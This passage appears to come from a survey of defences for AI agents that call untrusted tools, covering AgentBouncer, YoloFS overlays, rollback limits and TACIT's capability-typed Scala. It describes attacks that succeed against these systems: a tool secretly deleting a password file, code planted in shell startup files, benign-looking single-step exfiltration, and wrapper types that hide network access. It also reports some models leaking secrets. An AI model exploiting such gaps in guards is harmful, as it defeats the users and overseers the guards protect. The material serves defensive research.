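All 85 attacks by malicious tools succeeded without protection, and 6 succeeded against AgentBouncer. One tool checked a proposed code change, as advertised, but also secretly deleted a system file of group passwords. AgentBouncer blocked only the deletion, and the agent finished its task. A rival system, which reacts to actions after they happen, killed the tool's process too late to save the file.

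AgentBouncer wrongly refused at least one request in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of harmless calls failed because of this, since most programs can handle a refused request. It added 47 seconds and $0.0036 to the average task. The language model made only about 8 of the 28,000 decisions in a task, and fixed rules and stored decisions handled the rest. Having the model judge them all would have taken more than 25 hours.

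Most of the attacks that succeeded were single steps that did not look harmful, such as reading a configuration file. The model's input includes the name of the file a program tries to change but not the new contents, so 5 of 20 attempts to plant code in a terminal startup file succeeded. Attacks that put hostile instructions in the user's task succeeded 14.12% of the time, against 7.06% for the others. The model also relies partly on the tool's description, which the supplier writes. This approach needs no profile in advance, but it replaces a readable limit with decisions that can vary between runs.

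### Holding effects back

A system can also use staged execution, in which a tool's changes go into a temporary layer, called an overlay, until the user commits them to the real files or discards them. The Brown University sandboxes use an overlay for the commands that tools start.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which does this for every file an agent can reach. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, while the original files stay as they were. At the end, the user gets a list of the files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and only the user can commit the changes. If an evasive save_note overwrote older notes, they would appear in this list as modified files, and the user could reject the changes.

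YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked like part of the task but still awaited the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS matched the usual success rate of 99% and interrupted the user less often.

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses overlays to let an agent try several solutions at once. Each attempt gets its own view of the files, which takes less than 0.35 milliseconds to create. The first attempt to succeed commits its changes, and the system discards the other attempts.

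Reading a secret cannot be staged, because nobody can make a program forget what it has read. YoloFS therefore asks the user before a command opens a sensitive file. Wang and Zheng isolate only files and processes, so messages to other computers would go out at once unless the system also held them until the commit. That would work for save_note, because its code ignores the reply from the statistics host, and for e-mail, which can wait as a draft. But a web search tool needs the answer before it can continue, so its request has to go out at once.

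Discarding local changes after a message has gone out can make matters worse. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an agent that asks a service to create a credential and fails before recording it. After the system restores the earlier state, the credential still exists, but the agent has no record of it and may request another. The paper found no general way to tie outside effects to an agent's saved states. Some services accept a unique number with each request and ignore repeats, and some actions have a remedy, such as refunding a payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offer a way to roll back.

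### Building the limit into the code

The need for inference arises because ordinary code does not state its effects. In a language that tracks capabilities in types, the compiler checks a statement of effects before the program runs, much as Lucassen proposed. Scala 3 has an experimental feature of this kind. A note-saving function could look like this:

```scala
def saveNote(text: String, notes: FileSystem^): Unit =
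  notes.access("dentist.txt").write(text)
```

The parameter `notes` is a capability in the strict sense, a reference that carries the right to use one folder. The `^` marks it for the compiler to track. The function receives no capability for the network, so the compiler rejects any version that tries to contact a host, even one that would do so only on a certain date. Testing for hidden conditions is unnecessary because code with the forbidden effect never runs.

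Odersky, Zhao and colleagues built a system called TACIT on this feature (*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, 2026). In place of ordinary tool calls, the agent writes short Scala programs, which TACIT compiles and runs. TACIT wraps secret files in a type that accepts only functions without capabilities, so the agent's code can calculate with a secret but cannot print it or send it anywhere. The result of the calculation stays wrapped as well.

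In 131 trials with hostile instructions or requests for secrets, neither of two models leaked anything through TACIT. When the secrets were ordinary text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked them in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Writing Scala instead of using ordinary tools did not make agents noticeably worse. Three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better on simulated customer service, and the one model tested on software repairs solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% with ordinary tools.

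Even with this guarantee, a program could reveal a little about a secret through its running time. The compiler also cannot check what an external command does, so if the agent starts one, the system has to rely on a list of permitted commands.

Most importantly for tools from strangers, TACIT checks the code that the agent writes, not the tools it calls. Existing tools sit behind Scala functions with handwritten types, which the compiler trusts. If save_note remained a Python program, its Scala wrapper's type could omit the network while the program still contacted stats.example.com. Unless the supplier rewrote the tool in a language that tracks capabilities, the user would still need a sandbox around it.
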